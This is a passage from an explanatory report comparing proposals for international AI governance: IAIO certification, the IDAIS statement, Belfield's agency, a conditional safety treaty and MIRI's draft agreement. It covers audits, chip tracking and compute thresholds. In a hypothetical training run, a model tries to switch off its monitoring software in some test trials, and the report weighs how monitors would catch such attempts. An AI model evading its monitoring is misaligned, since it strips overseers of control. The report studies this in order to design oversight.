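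*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a short summary of the plan by Trager, Kreps and Harack, says that "just a few major players" might start by agreeing on standards and rely on the trade rules to bring in other countries. The only funding it mentions is possible investment by aligned states. Countries too small to build a regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor their companies, while keeping the power to impose penalties.

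The staff of today's institutes would fit most naturally into that monitoring service and the drafting of test standards. They would fit less well into the national half of the design, because the proposal presumed that leading countries would soon have regulators with licensing powers, which the British and American institutes lack. Britain would fail an IAIO audit today because it has no licensing law.

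### A regulator that fails its audit

Ardenia, an invented country, has one company that trains frontier models, twelve large data centres and a regulator with thirty staff. It applies for a certificate. The auditors read its statute first and pass it, because its parliament copied the international standards almost word for word.

They then look at the regulator. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists the sort of criteria they might use: whether a dedicated body has a clear mandate, how free it is from political and corporate influence, and whether it has the money, staff and expertise it needs. Ardenia has a dedicated body, but its director answers to the ministry of industry, which owns a fifth of the AI company, and only four of its thirty staff know how to test a model. They find in the files that the regulator approved the company's latest model based on the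 company's own test report.

The chip accounts are worse. Ardenia's data-centre operators have declared 50,000 advanced chips. The exporting states' records, which the IAIO also holds, show deliveries of 80,000. If each chip sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second, the missing 30,000 could together perform 3 × 10¹⁹ a second and pass the threshold of 10²⁴ operations in about nine hours. They may be in storage, or spread among universities in clusters too small to need a licence. The regulator fails the audit because it doesn't know where the chips are, even though the auditors have no evidence of a forbidden training run.

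A sensible organisation would offer help before imposing a penalty. After ICAO audited the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016 and found a serious safety problem, specialists from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff, and France, Britain and Singapore donated courses. Members of the Network could lend Ardenia people who know how to test models, and perhaps a few who could help it trace chips.

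Suppose Ardenia accepts the training but will not move its regulator out of the industry ministry, and the IAIO withholds the certificate. The certified states' import laws then bar their shops from selling Ardenian accounting software that runs on the company's model. A foreign carmaker that used the model in its design work has to replace it or lose those markets. Chip exporters stop deliveries. A certified state that keeps buying the software puts its own certificate at risk.

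Ardenia still has its 80,000 chips, and its model continues to run. Foreign customers may still reach it online, since customs officers can stop a shipment of chips much more easily than a web service. Trager and colleagues admit that trade controls would have to evolve to deal with software. Ardenia could also complain to the World Trade Organization. Trager and colleagues respond that trade law allows restrictions for safety and essential security if they do not discriminate arbitrarily, and that an audit against a published international standard would help to show that they do not.

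The penalties work because Ardenia needs certified markets and foreign chips more than the certified states need Ardenia. That is not true of the United States, which has several of the leading AI companies and designs most of the chips.

### The Venice statement

In September 2024 prominent scientists in both China and the West supported the approach at the third meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series in which such scientists try to agree on how to limit the risks of advanced AI. Professors Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the meeting in Venice, according to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The signatories on the website *International Dialogues on AI Safety* include Kwok-Yan Lam, the head of Singapore's institute, and Tang Jie, chief scientist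 of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) called for an international body to bring together national AI safety authorities, which would work together on "the development and auditing of AI safety regulations across different jurisdictions". The body would first ensure that every state adopted a minimum set of precautions, including a register of advanced models, rules on what developers must disclose, and tripwires, which are warning signs that set off an agreed response.

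Later the body could set verification standards and use them to check how each country applied a Safety Assurance Framework. Under this framework, a developer whose model crossed an early-warning threshold would have to give its national authority a safety case, a quantitative argument that the system is safe. States could make access to their markets depend on compliance, the same penalty as under the IAIO.

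The signatories praised the institutes and asked governments to fund them properly. They also asked states to develop "authorities" that could detect and respond to AI incidents, but they did not say the institutes should become these authorities, and most institutes have no power to respond to incidents. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which launched two months later, took on no auditing role.

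The statement does not explain how an audit would work, who would belong to the body or who would pay for it. It does propose separate research funds, partly for methods that let one state check another's claims without exposing secrets. Governments and philanthropists would contribute, and the funds would grow to a "significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development.

Gardels reprinted the recommendations in slightly different wording in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, an article in *Noema* magazine. This version puts the funds' target at a third of AI research and development and calls for "eventual auditing" of regulations. The added word "eventual" makes the new body look more like a meeting place that might become an auditor after some years. Gardels compares the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed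 nuclear weapons from 1957 and, he writes, influenced several arms control treaties. The comparison suggests how a statement like this might have an effect, but Pugwash depended on governments that were prepared to negotiate.

In economics, a public good benefits everyone, whether or not they helped pay for it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) considers how far this idea applies to AI, drawing lessons from climate change, nuclear safety and global health. The idea fits the case for audits rather well, because a country with lax rules still benefits from its neighbours' caution, and an audit would at least let those neighbours see what it was doing.

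### From the institutes to an agency, in Belfield's plan

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, gives the institutes a much larger role. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024), written in September 2024 and posted in July 2025, describes how national rules could grow into an international agency with its own monitoring. The proposal depends on the most capable models continuing to need far more computation than anyone can easily hide.

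National rules would come first. They would apply to training runs above 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the IAIO's illustrative figure, and tighten as the risks grew. Companies that already had to notify their government before a large training run would later have to submit a risk assessment, and might eventually need permission. Security requirements would rise with a model's capabilities. Belfield wrote that in 2024 no AI company's security was likely to keep out organised cybercriminals. Data centres would send in anonymous reports on how customers used the chips. An auditor could also send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips, and a chip busy with an undeclared training run would answer late. The institutes would test finished models, and a regulator could use the results to delay a release.

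An International AI Agency (IAIA) would then harmonise these national systems and monitor them. Belfield sets out five phases:

1. The institutes evaluate the next generation of frontier models during 2025 and show that their tests are useful.
2. The Network sets up secure ways to share data, and its members begin to specialise.
3. Governments use the international AI summits to agree on safeguards, which are common standards for companies and regulators. The summits get a permanent secretariat.
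4. Monitoring begins. At first it means comparing what companies promised with what they published and what the institutes found. Remote checks on chips come later.
5. Auditors make trial visits to the largest data centres, where they examine randomly chosen chips for tampering.

In the second phase, the institutes agree on the best steps for testing a particular danger, and each uses those steps at home. This in effect creates an international standard before any agency exists to issue it. The IAIA would then inherit the standard and the institutes' experience with it. Like the IAEA, it would also have a duty to spread the technology's benefits, which would give countries without frontier companies a reason to join.

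The IAIA would get its leverage from a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty's rule against exporting nuclear material to states that do not accept safeguards. Members would not sell large quantities of the newest AI chips to a country unless the IAIA had found it compliant. This needs fewer participants than the IAIO's import ban, because companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea dominate the chip supply chain. Customs officers can also intercept chip shipments. Belfield argues that countries could not get around the agreement by stockpiling chips, because each generation goes out of date within a few years.

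The most ambitious part of the plan is a joint project in which the United States, its allies and the leading companies would share the cost of frontier training runs, possibly hundreds of billions of dollars. If the project carried out most of these runs, the IAIA would have fewer sites to monitor, but the project would concentrate a great deal of power in one organisation.

Belfield sees the IAIA and the IAIO as points on a spectrum. The IAIO would examine governments, while the IAIA would also monitor particular companies and computing clusters. The IAIA would probably consist of American allies because of US-China rivalry, Chinese objections to existing chip controls, and fear of espionage.

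He also replies to the usual objections to an IAEA for AI. Critics say governments disagree about the risks, and he answers that test results will help settle the matter. They also say software is intangible, and he points to the buildings, chips and electricity that training requires. He concedes that the case for his plan would be much weaker if large clusters became less important, either because algorithms improved or because training was spread over many sites. A year later, Harack and colleagues assumed that developers would manage to spread training in this way.

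By the time Belfield posted the paper, the largest AI power no longer had the compute-based rules that the IAIA was meant to harmonise. President Biden's 2023 executive order had introduced the American reporting threshold of 10²⁶, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, six months before the paper appeared. The institutes still went on to evaluate the new models, and the Network has since agreed on some common methods.

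| Proposal | Mandate | Members | Funding | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, Governance Organization | Standards and help with adoption; perhaps monitoring | Ideally all countries, especially those with frontier companies; a smaller club is possible | Not specified | Left open; may be an existing body |
| Trager and colleagues, IAIO | Standards, certification of countries, monitoring of companies on request | A few states at first, then all that want access to their markets | Investment by aligned states; no budget | No treaty; national trade laws |
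| IDAIS, body of safety authorities | Minimum precautions, auditing of regulations, later verification | Not specified; signatories come from China and the West | None for the body; separate research funds | Agreements between states, of no stated form |
| Belfield, IAIA | Safeguards, monitoring, eventually inspections, sharing of benefits | Probably American allies, without China | No budget for the agency | Gradual growth from the Network and summits; an international agreement on chips |

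### Can the auditor trust the inspector?

All these designs except the later stages of Belfield's depend heavily on what a national regulator tells the international body. The IAEA's process for judging a whole country, which it calls state evaluation, is a useful test of that dependence. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes the process, which the agency repeats roughly once a year. Its analysts combine what the state reports, what the agency's inspectors collect, and everything else, including news, scientific papers, trade data and tips from other governments. They compare these sources and follow up discrepancies, so a state that wants to deceive them has to make its reports agree with evidence it does not control.

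Krawec looks for equivalents of 24 of the IAEA's tools that could be applied to AI models or computing hardware. She asks how hard each would be technically, whether one country or organisation could introduce it alone, who would want it, and how long it would take. A public database of open information about AI developers scores well because researchers could build one without permission. The IAEA's version gathers new items twice a day, and analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting it. Voluntary disclosures by companies score in the middle. An inventory of the hardware in a data centre, the counterpart of a nuclear plant's list of its uranium and plutonium, scores low because no organisation has the authority to demand it.

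In a pure two-level design, the international agency relies on the regulator's files instead of making the visits that an IAEA inspector would make. The second stream therefore runs through the same government as the first, and only the third remains independent, though it is limited. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses public searches to grade countries on, among other things, whether their accreditation bodies belong to international recognition schemes and whether they have signed agreements to cooperate on AI regulation. Such searches can show that an agreement exists, but rarely whether anyone enforces it.

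The IAEA also starts from a state's own accounts, but its inspectors check them on site. Trager and colleagues deliberately keep the international body away from the most advanced companies, so that domestic agencies can serve as a "firewall" that stops trade secrets from reaching foreigners. The same firewall would hide a regulator's favours to its national champion. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, as saying that people would have less faith in an elevator if the building's owner had issued its inspection certificate.

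In aviation, for example, the FAA allowed Boeing's own employees to do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, which crashed in October 2018 and again in March 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and most other large markets followed within days, before the FAA did. Foreign regulators had accepted American certification for years and withdrew their trust only after two disasters that nobody could conceal. An AI model that exceeded an agreed limit in a private data centre might do no visible harm until much later, if ever.

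Auditors could repeat some of the regulator's work. Suppose a regulator has approved twenty models and falsified two of the test reports. If the auditors repeat five tests at random, the chance that they miss both false reports is 15/20 × 14/19, or about 55 per cent, so they have about a 45 per cent chance of finding at least one. Repeating ten tests raises that to 76 per cent. The auditors would need access to the models, which the firewall is supposed to prevent, though staff from other countries' institutes could watch the national testers repeat the tests without handling the weights themselves. Even repeating every test would not reveal a model that the regulator had left off the list.

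Chips can provide evidence that the regulator does not control, as they did in Ardenia. The IAIO could keep a register of who owns them, and Belfield describes chips that confirm their own location. A server near the declared data centre sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply from a chip 8,000 kilometres away would arrive at least 53 milliseconds late. This would detect smuggling, but it would not reveal what a correctly located chip was computing. Current chips would need new security features before anyone could rely on the replies.

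The international body could also be biased. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes an overseer for the private firms that audit AI companies, similar to the American board that supervises the accountants of listed companies. Several governments would appoint and remove its board members, and its funding would come from varied sources, so that no single government could capture it. The IAIO would need similar protection, especially if it reserved seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as Trager and colleagues suggest it might.

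The risk that a government will shield its companies depends on the rule being enforced. A government has little reason to cover for a company whose model helps terrorists make a chemical weapon, because its own citizens could be among the victims, so an outside audit of its regulator would mostly find incompetence. But a government might believe that breaking a limit on training computation would bring a military or economic lead, and the regulator's superiors would then have a reason to hide violations. Military systems also lie outside the IAIO's mandate, so a government could move a forbidden project from a company to its defence ministry and keep its certificate.

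## Could a treaty make the network of institutes its own overseer?

Governments that distrust each other's regulators could sign a treaty under which their AI safety institutes judge the most advanced models together. The clearest published version of this idea is the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed in March 2025 in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Two of the three work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit concerned with human extinction risks. The Observatory had sketched the treaty a few months earlier in an essay, *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*.

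The treaty is conditional, so it would stop nothing on the day it took effect. It builds on "if-then commitments", in which a government or company promises in advance what it will do if a model shows a certain dangerous ability. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others recommended such commitments in *Science* in 2024. Countries would keep developing AI until the institutes judged that a model had come too close to escaping human control, and would then halt the unsafe training within their borders. PauseAI, an activist group, wants a treaty that pauses development worldwide. According to the Observatory's essay, many people find this politically unpalatable, since AI can also do a lot of good and the danger may still be some way off. One reader replied that the alternative was to race to the brink and hope to be able to stop there.

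### What earlier proposals agreed on

Scholefield and colleagues first reviewed international agreements that others had proposed since 2023. Most of these proposals rely on a compute threshold, partly because governments can track chips more easily than software and partly because more computation has tended to produce more capable models. The researchers treat such a threshold as an "initial filter" that identifies models needing a closer look but does not show that any of them is dangerous.

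Proposers disagree widely about the threshold. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's draft treaty to cap training sets it at 10²¹ operations, and Tolga Bilge's sets it at 10²³. Trager and colleagues used 10²⁴ as an illustration for their certification scheme, and PauseAI chose 10²⁵. Legislators have mostly preferred higher figures. The table shows how long a cluster of 20,000 chips, each sustaining 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take to reach each threshold.

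| Threshold (operations) | Proposal or law | Time for 20,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil | 50 seconds |
| 10²³ | Bilge | 83 minutes |
| 10²⁴ | Trager and colleagues | 14 hours |
| 10²⁵ | PauseAI; the EU's AI Act | 6 days |
| 10²⁶ | President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked; a California bill, SB 1047, that the governor vetoed | 58 days |

A single server with eight chips would pass the lowest threshold in a day and a half, so the treaty that sets it would apply to many university laboratories. Some drafts add a higher threshold above which only a joint international laboratory may train models, and Bilge would ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt an international laboratory.

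The reviewed authors also disagree about whether to seek a treaty. Some expect great-power rivalry to rule one out for years and prefer voluntary codes and standards. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos recommend a framework convention, a broad treaty whose details governments settle in later protocols, as they did for climate change. Scholefield and colleagues chose a binding treaty because the risks are severe and cross borders. They admit that the public and politicians may first have to see the risk differently, and they suggest that companies report incidents in which AI causes harm to build up evidence.

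### Three audits above a threshold

The treaty leaves the institutes to set the compute threshold, revise it and decide how to calculate it. They would decide, for example, whether to count only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, or also the later stages that teach it to solve problems and follow instructions. They could add other measures to the threshold if compute proved a poor guide.

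A developer whose model crossed the threshold would face three audits:

- **The model.** Institutes or other public bodies would test it during development, at intervals the institutes approve. They would have grey-box or white-box access, which means seeing some or all of the model's inner workings. With full access they can also retrain it, whereas an ordinary user can only send it questions.
- **Information security.** Auditors would check how well the company protects its code, its data and the model's weights, because a thief could strip out the safety training and make the model more dangerous.
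- **Governance.** Auditors would examine how the company assesses risks and prepares for emergencies, and whether it has a safety culture. The nuclear industry uses this term for an organisation whose people put safety first. The IAEA assesses it by visiting a plant, reading its documents and interviewing staff.

Accredited private firms could carry out the security and governance audits. Other high-risk industries already have such audits, which probably expose fewer secrets. The institutes would then test models, which they already know how to do, and would not have to learn to inspect a company's security and management.

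Cloud providers would have to identify their customers and report how much computation each uses. Governments would check each other's compliance through customs and financial records, satellite images, inspections and perhaps hardware built into chips. Scholefield and colleagues rank customs and financial intelligence as the most feasible methods and hardware as the least. Ideally, the treaty would cover military models as well as civilian ones. That would close a gap in Trager and colleagues' plan, but defence ministries would have to give institutes access to their systems.

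### Who could order a pause

Under the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, if the institutes determine that a model poses an unacceptable risk, member states "should ensure its development is paused". States bear the ultimate responsibility for enforcement. The institutes would therefore have less power than in the authors' summary, which describes a network "with authority to pause development if risks are unacceptable". An institute's finding would oblige a government to act, but no institute could give an order to a company, let alone to a foreign government.

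The provisions don't say which institutes make the finding or how many must agree. The review cites Ziosi and colleagues' concern that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country. Institutes would then have to accept each other's results, with the American institute judging American models and the Chinese institute judging Chinese ones. The network would oversee itself only in the sense that each member vouched for its own country's companies. To avoid that, governments would have to let foreign institutes examine the models and take part in the decision.

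The voting rule would then matter a great deal. Suppose ten institutes test a model independently, and each has a 40 per cent chance of recognising a dangerous model and a 10 per cent chance of wrongly calling a safe one dangerous. If a single objection triggers a pause, the network stops a dangerous model 99 per cent of the time, but it stops a safe one 65 per cent of the time. If six must object, it almost never stops a safe model, but it stops a dangerous one only 17 per cent of the time. Institutes with shared methods would tend to make the same mistakes, which would narrow the gap between the two rules' results. Even so, a country with leading AI companies would be unlikely to accept the first rule, and a country afraid of those companies would have little reason to trust the second.

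The provisions also don't define an unacceptable risk. The Observatory's essay suggests, as an example, that a developer might have to show that the risk of losing control of its model is below 0.002 per cent a year, which it describes as the level people accept for nuclear reactors. The later paper cites an American regulatory goal of less than 0.01 per cent a year for serious damage to a reactor's core, which is five times as lenient. Neither figure helps much without a way to measure the risk. To show from experience alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that the risk of an accident is below 0.002 per cent a year, a regulator would need about 150,000 years of operation without one. Reactor engineers instead estimate the risk by combining the known failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, but nobody has a comparable list of parts for a neural network.

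Legislators could define the harm instead of the probability. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential draft for American legislation, obtained by the news outlet Politico. The draft would block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Institutes would still have to judge whether a model was likely to cause that much harm, but they would share a definition of the harm.

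Scholefield and colleagues specify no penalty for a state that refuses to order a pause, and no court or council to hear the case. Under the general law of treaties, the usual response to a serious breach is for the other parties to suspend their own obligations. That would free them to resume dangerous training, restarting the race the treaty is meant to prevent. Their review cites research finding that treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and include means of enforcement. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and shared benefits the most promising incentives for an AI agreement, but their proposed treaty includes neither.

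They say the treaty must include the United States and China to be effective. They set no conditions for joining and do not specify funding, so national budgets would presumably pay for the testing. They also do not say how many ratifications would bring the treaty into force. If negotiators set no rule, international law by default requires every negotiating state to agree to be bound, so one reluctant government could delay the treaty indefinitely.

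### One training run, from the threshold to a decision

Ardenia, the invented country whose regulator failed its audit, has since set up an institute and joined the treaty. The member institutes have set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations. Ardenia's AI company, which is one-fifth owned by the ministry of industry, rents 20,000 chips for a 35-day training run of 6 × 10²⁵ operations. The data-centre operator reports the booking. Accredited auditors have checked the company's security and management, and the institutes have approved tests at 1, 2 and 4 × 10²⁵ operations and at the end of the run.

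The run crosses the threshold on the sixth day. Tests on a copy of the model from that day find nothing alarming. On the twelfth day the company hands over a second copy, and the institutes spend ten days testing it. They run 500 trials in which the model has a chance to switch off its monitoring software, and it tries to do so in four.

By the time the results arrive, the run has reached 3.7 × 10²⁵ operations, so the institutes are discussing a model that had little more than half as much training as the current one. They could have required the company to pause training until then, but at $2 an hour for each chip, ten idle days would have cost $9.6 million, more than a quarter of the $33 million for the whole run, unless the company found other work for the chips.

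The company answers with a safety case, arguing that its monitoring software catches 95 per cent of such attempts and that other safeguards would contain the rest. The institutes calculate that a model with 10,000 such opportunities a day inside the company would make 80 attempts, of which the software would miss four. Ardenia's institute considers this acceptable because none of the four attempts seen in the trials was skilful. Two foreign institutes disagree because the finished model will be more skilful than the copy they tested.

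If Ardenia's institute has the final word, training continues. If the institutes vote and the objectors win, the Ardenian government must stop the training, which requires a domestic law that lets it halt a private company's work. It must also act against a company it partly owns. If it does so on day 30, the company stops the run but keeps the model, which it can go on improving with far less computation than the run required. Foreign satellites show nothing unusual, because the data centre is busy with other customers and uses as much electricity as before. To find out whether the pause is real, someone has to go in and examine what the chips are doing. Scholefield and colleagues say only that giving inspections to an international institution may be beneficial, since it could reduce suspicion between states.

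The pause has no end date. The institutes must be convinced that the risk is acceptable, and the company may not know what evidence would convince them.

### Testers with a veto

At present an institute that dislikes what it finds in an unreleased model can only publish or advise. If a bad result could halt a run worth tens of millions of dollars, a developer would have reason to give the testers only what the law required. A treaty could compel access more easily than willing help, which testers need because the people who built a model often know best how to draw out its abilities, as some developers point out. The review acknowledges the developers' expertise but also notes their conflict of interest, and on balance favours outside testers.

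The essay argues that the institutes are the right judges because they are public, and so independent of AI companies, which are mostly private. But they still answer to their governments, and the US administration reportedly directed CAISI to stop publishing its test findings. Several institutes also sit in ministries whose job includes promoting the industry. The United States once had an Atomic Energy Commission that both promoted and regulated nuclear power, but Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave regulation to a separate body. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, by contrast, would have the same institutes set the threshold, test the models and decide whether the results were acceptable. Governments could reduce the conflict by keeping the institutes as testers and giving the decision to a board that weighs their evidence, although Scholefield and colleagues don't propose one.

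Most institutes lack power over companies at home. The treaty partly makes up for this by placing the duty on the state, which can use whichever office has the power, as the American administration did when it made Anthropic suspend access to a model. But a government that relies on another office can still choose whether to use it. Britain would have to pass new legislation before it could promise to halt anything, while the EU's AI Office already has some of the legal means.

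### Whether tests can settle the question

Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers generally regard evaluation as an immature science, partly because nobody can think of every way a model might cause harm. They quote the British institute's own view that tests cannot currently certify a system as safe.

The review also describes a dispute over who should have to prove what. Luca Righetti argues that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but that a model that passes isn't necessarily dangerous, since one that answers questions about biology may be no help to an amateur who wants to make a weapon. He wants tests so demanding that a pass would convince politicians to act, such as a controlled trial of whether amateurs can make a weapon with the model's help. Miotti and Wasil would require developers to give positive evidence of safety,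 though they concede that nobody can yet explain how a model reaches its conclusions.

The treaty's wording contains both positions. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But the duty to pause arises only when they "determine" that it does pose one, which puts the burden on the institutes. Both readings lead to the same result for a model that is plainly safe or plainly dangerous. Ardenia's model was neither, and in such cases whether training continues depends on the reading. Negotiators would need to settle the question in the text, because otherwise each government will apply the reading that suits its own companies.

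Evidence since March 2025 suggests that the uncertain cases will be common. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a non-profit evaluator, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities which help models do AI research were also getting harder to measure. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same month, METR had unusually good access to a leading company. Even so, much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained significantly uncertain. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Under the treaty, an institute that had to vote on another country's model from a redacted report would know less than METR did. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on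 Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists assessing loss-of-control risk, the judgement on which a pause would most depend, as a subject for research.

Safety cases offer a partial answer. The developer would have to combine test scores, security measures and monitoring into one argument that others could challenge, so the institutes would not have to base a decision on scores alone. Scholefield and colleagues would let the institutes require safety cases, and a stronger treaty would probably make them compulsory.

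### What a compute threshold still catches

Algorithmic progress has made training compute a weaker basis for deciding which models the institutes examine. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), these include models that set new performance benchmarks, and Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the figure in President Biden's order, would therefore have missed most of Anthropic's new models that year.

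*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 study by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, estimates that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations in one January would take 1.7 × 10²⁵ the next and less than 3 × 10²⁴ the year after. To keep covering equally capable models, a threshold would have to fall by about 14 per cent a month, or tenfold every fifteen months. If diplomats met once a year to revise it, as Miotti and Wasil propose, then by the end of the year a developer could stay just under the limit and train a model that would have taken about six times the limit at the start. If the institutes revised it every two months, such a model would have taken only about a third more than the limit.

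This is a good argument for the treaty's decision to leave the number to technical bodies. But the institutes would need to know how efficient the companies' methods are, and companies usually keep their training computation secret. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the computation needed to train Claude models, and that disclosing the real figures put the company at a competitive disadvantage. A treaty would have to require every company to disclose its training computation.

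Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs since June 2026, and McCandlish accepts that it would probably bring more of his own company's models under regulation. David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, objects that this is about a hundredth of the level of the leading models. He argues in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) that it could burden smaller developers and so give the richest laboratories an edge. A lower threshold would also give the institutes more models to test under the treaty.

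It would also make cheating easier. A cluster of 2,000 chips can reach 10²⁵ operations in 58 days, and 2,000 chips are much harder to spot from orbit or in customs records than 20,000. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called Kaplan's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying computation. Vladimir Nesov replied there that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, and that the strongest may have used more. He guessed that even with the newest methods a developer would need about 10²⁶ operations to match one of them. If he is right, compute limits can still catch the most dangerous models for a while, though by a shrinking margin.

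What the institutes count towards a threshold also matters. In Kaplan's data, three successive Claude models, Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, did almost equally well in pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Such gains can come from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its results. A threshold that counted only pretraining would miss these gains, and Kaplan warns that limiting pretraining alone could push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks.

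One option is to stop counting single runs. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log all its chip use, including the experiments that produce better algorithms, and that auditors check the log. They argue that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. Kaplan would combine several measurements: a finished model's capabilities, its ability to escape monitoring, and how far AI takes part in developing its successors. The institutes are better suited to Kaplan's approach than to auditing chip logs, since much of it consists of testing models. But a treaty that relied on it would have no early warning from monitoring chip use, and could require a pause only after a developer had built the dangerous model and the testers had recognised it.

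## Why do some treaty drafts set up a new agency without the institutes?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, expects superhuman AI built with today's methods to end in catastrophe, so it wants governments to act before anyone can build a dangerous model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. The halt would last until researchers knew how to build it safely, possibly for decades. A new Coalition Technical Body would coordinate compliance checks, and the AI safety institutes would have no part in it.

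### What the Coalition Technical Body would monitor

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by what they can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit computation. Their draft agreement would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval, and smaller runs would not. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations. These limits are low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train DeepSeek-V3, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴.

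To enforce the limits, the technical body has to know where the chips are. It would monitor the factories and track each new chip to its data centre. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists supply-chain bottlenecks that would help. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. However, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has begun to develop its own supply chain.

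Governments would also have to find the chips that already exist. The agreement covers any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, every such cluster would have to be in a facility that its government had declared. Large data centres could stay where they were, under the same owners, but the owners of small clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely. The timetable in the appendix is slower. Governments would monitor clusters of more than 10,000 chips from the first day and those of more than 100 by day 100, but would have two years to find the smallest.

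Inspectors would check what the chips were doing by using cameras, measuring power and network traffic, and rerunning some of the computations that operators had declared. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables could prevent training while still letting finished models run. If the technical body could not verify what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

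For a training run that needs approval, the developer would hand over its training code and give supervised access to its data. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector would both have to be on site and approve the run in writing. They would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could then ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if they showed worrying abilities.

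Algorithmic progress would soon weaken these limits. Sixteen H100s, which could remain unmonitored, would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. After two years of such progress, the same chips could train an equally capable model in 81 days, or in 20 days at the sixfold rate that Epoch AI and Google DeepMind researchers estimated in 2025. The agreement therefore restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips. Its drafters admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but think the alternative is monitoring home computers.

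Each government would still create or empower a domestic agency to stay in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, explain the rules and punish violations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, so following the careers of the most important people looks feasible. A government could give this job to its institute, which already knows many of them. But researchers who now talk freely to the institute's testers might stop doing so if the same office could prosecute them.

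### Whose inspectors they would be

Scher and colleagues believe that neither the United States nor China would accept a conclusion it had not reached through its own analysis. Under the agreement, the inspectors who approve training runs would represent the two countries, as would the auditors embedded in high-risk organisations such as former AI companies. At least at first, the two governments would also make up the Executive Council, which oversees the technical body. Each government could veto the technical body's decisions, and the body would have to share everything it learned with both.

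*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion draft, proposes a more conventional international agency. It is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The two drafts share much of their wording, but in this one the International Superintelligence Agency would employ the inspectors and auditors itself. Its council would have fifteen member states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The agency would keep what it learned about declared training runs to itself unless it found a violation.

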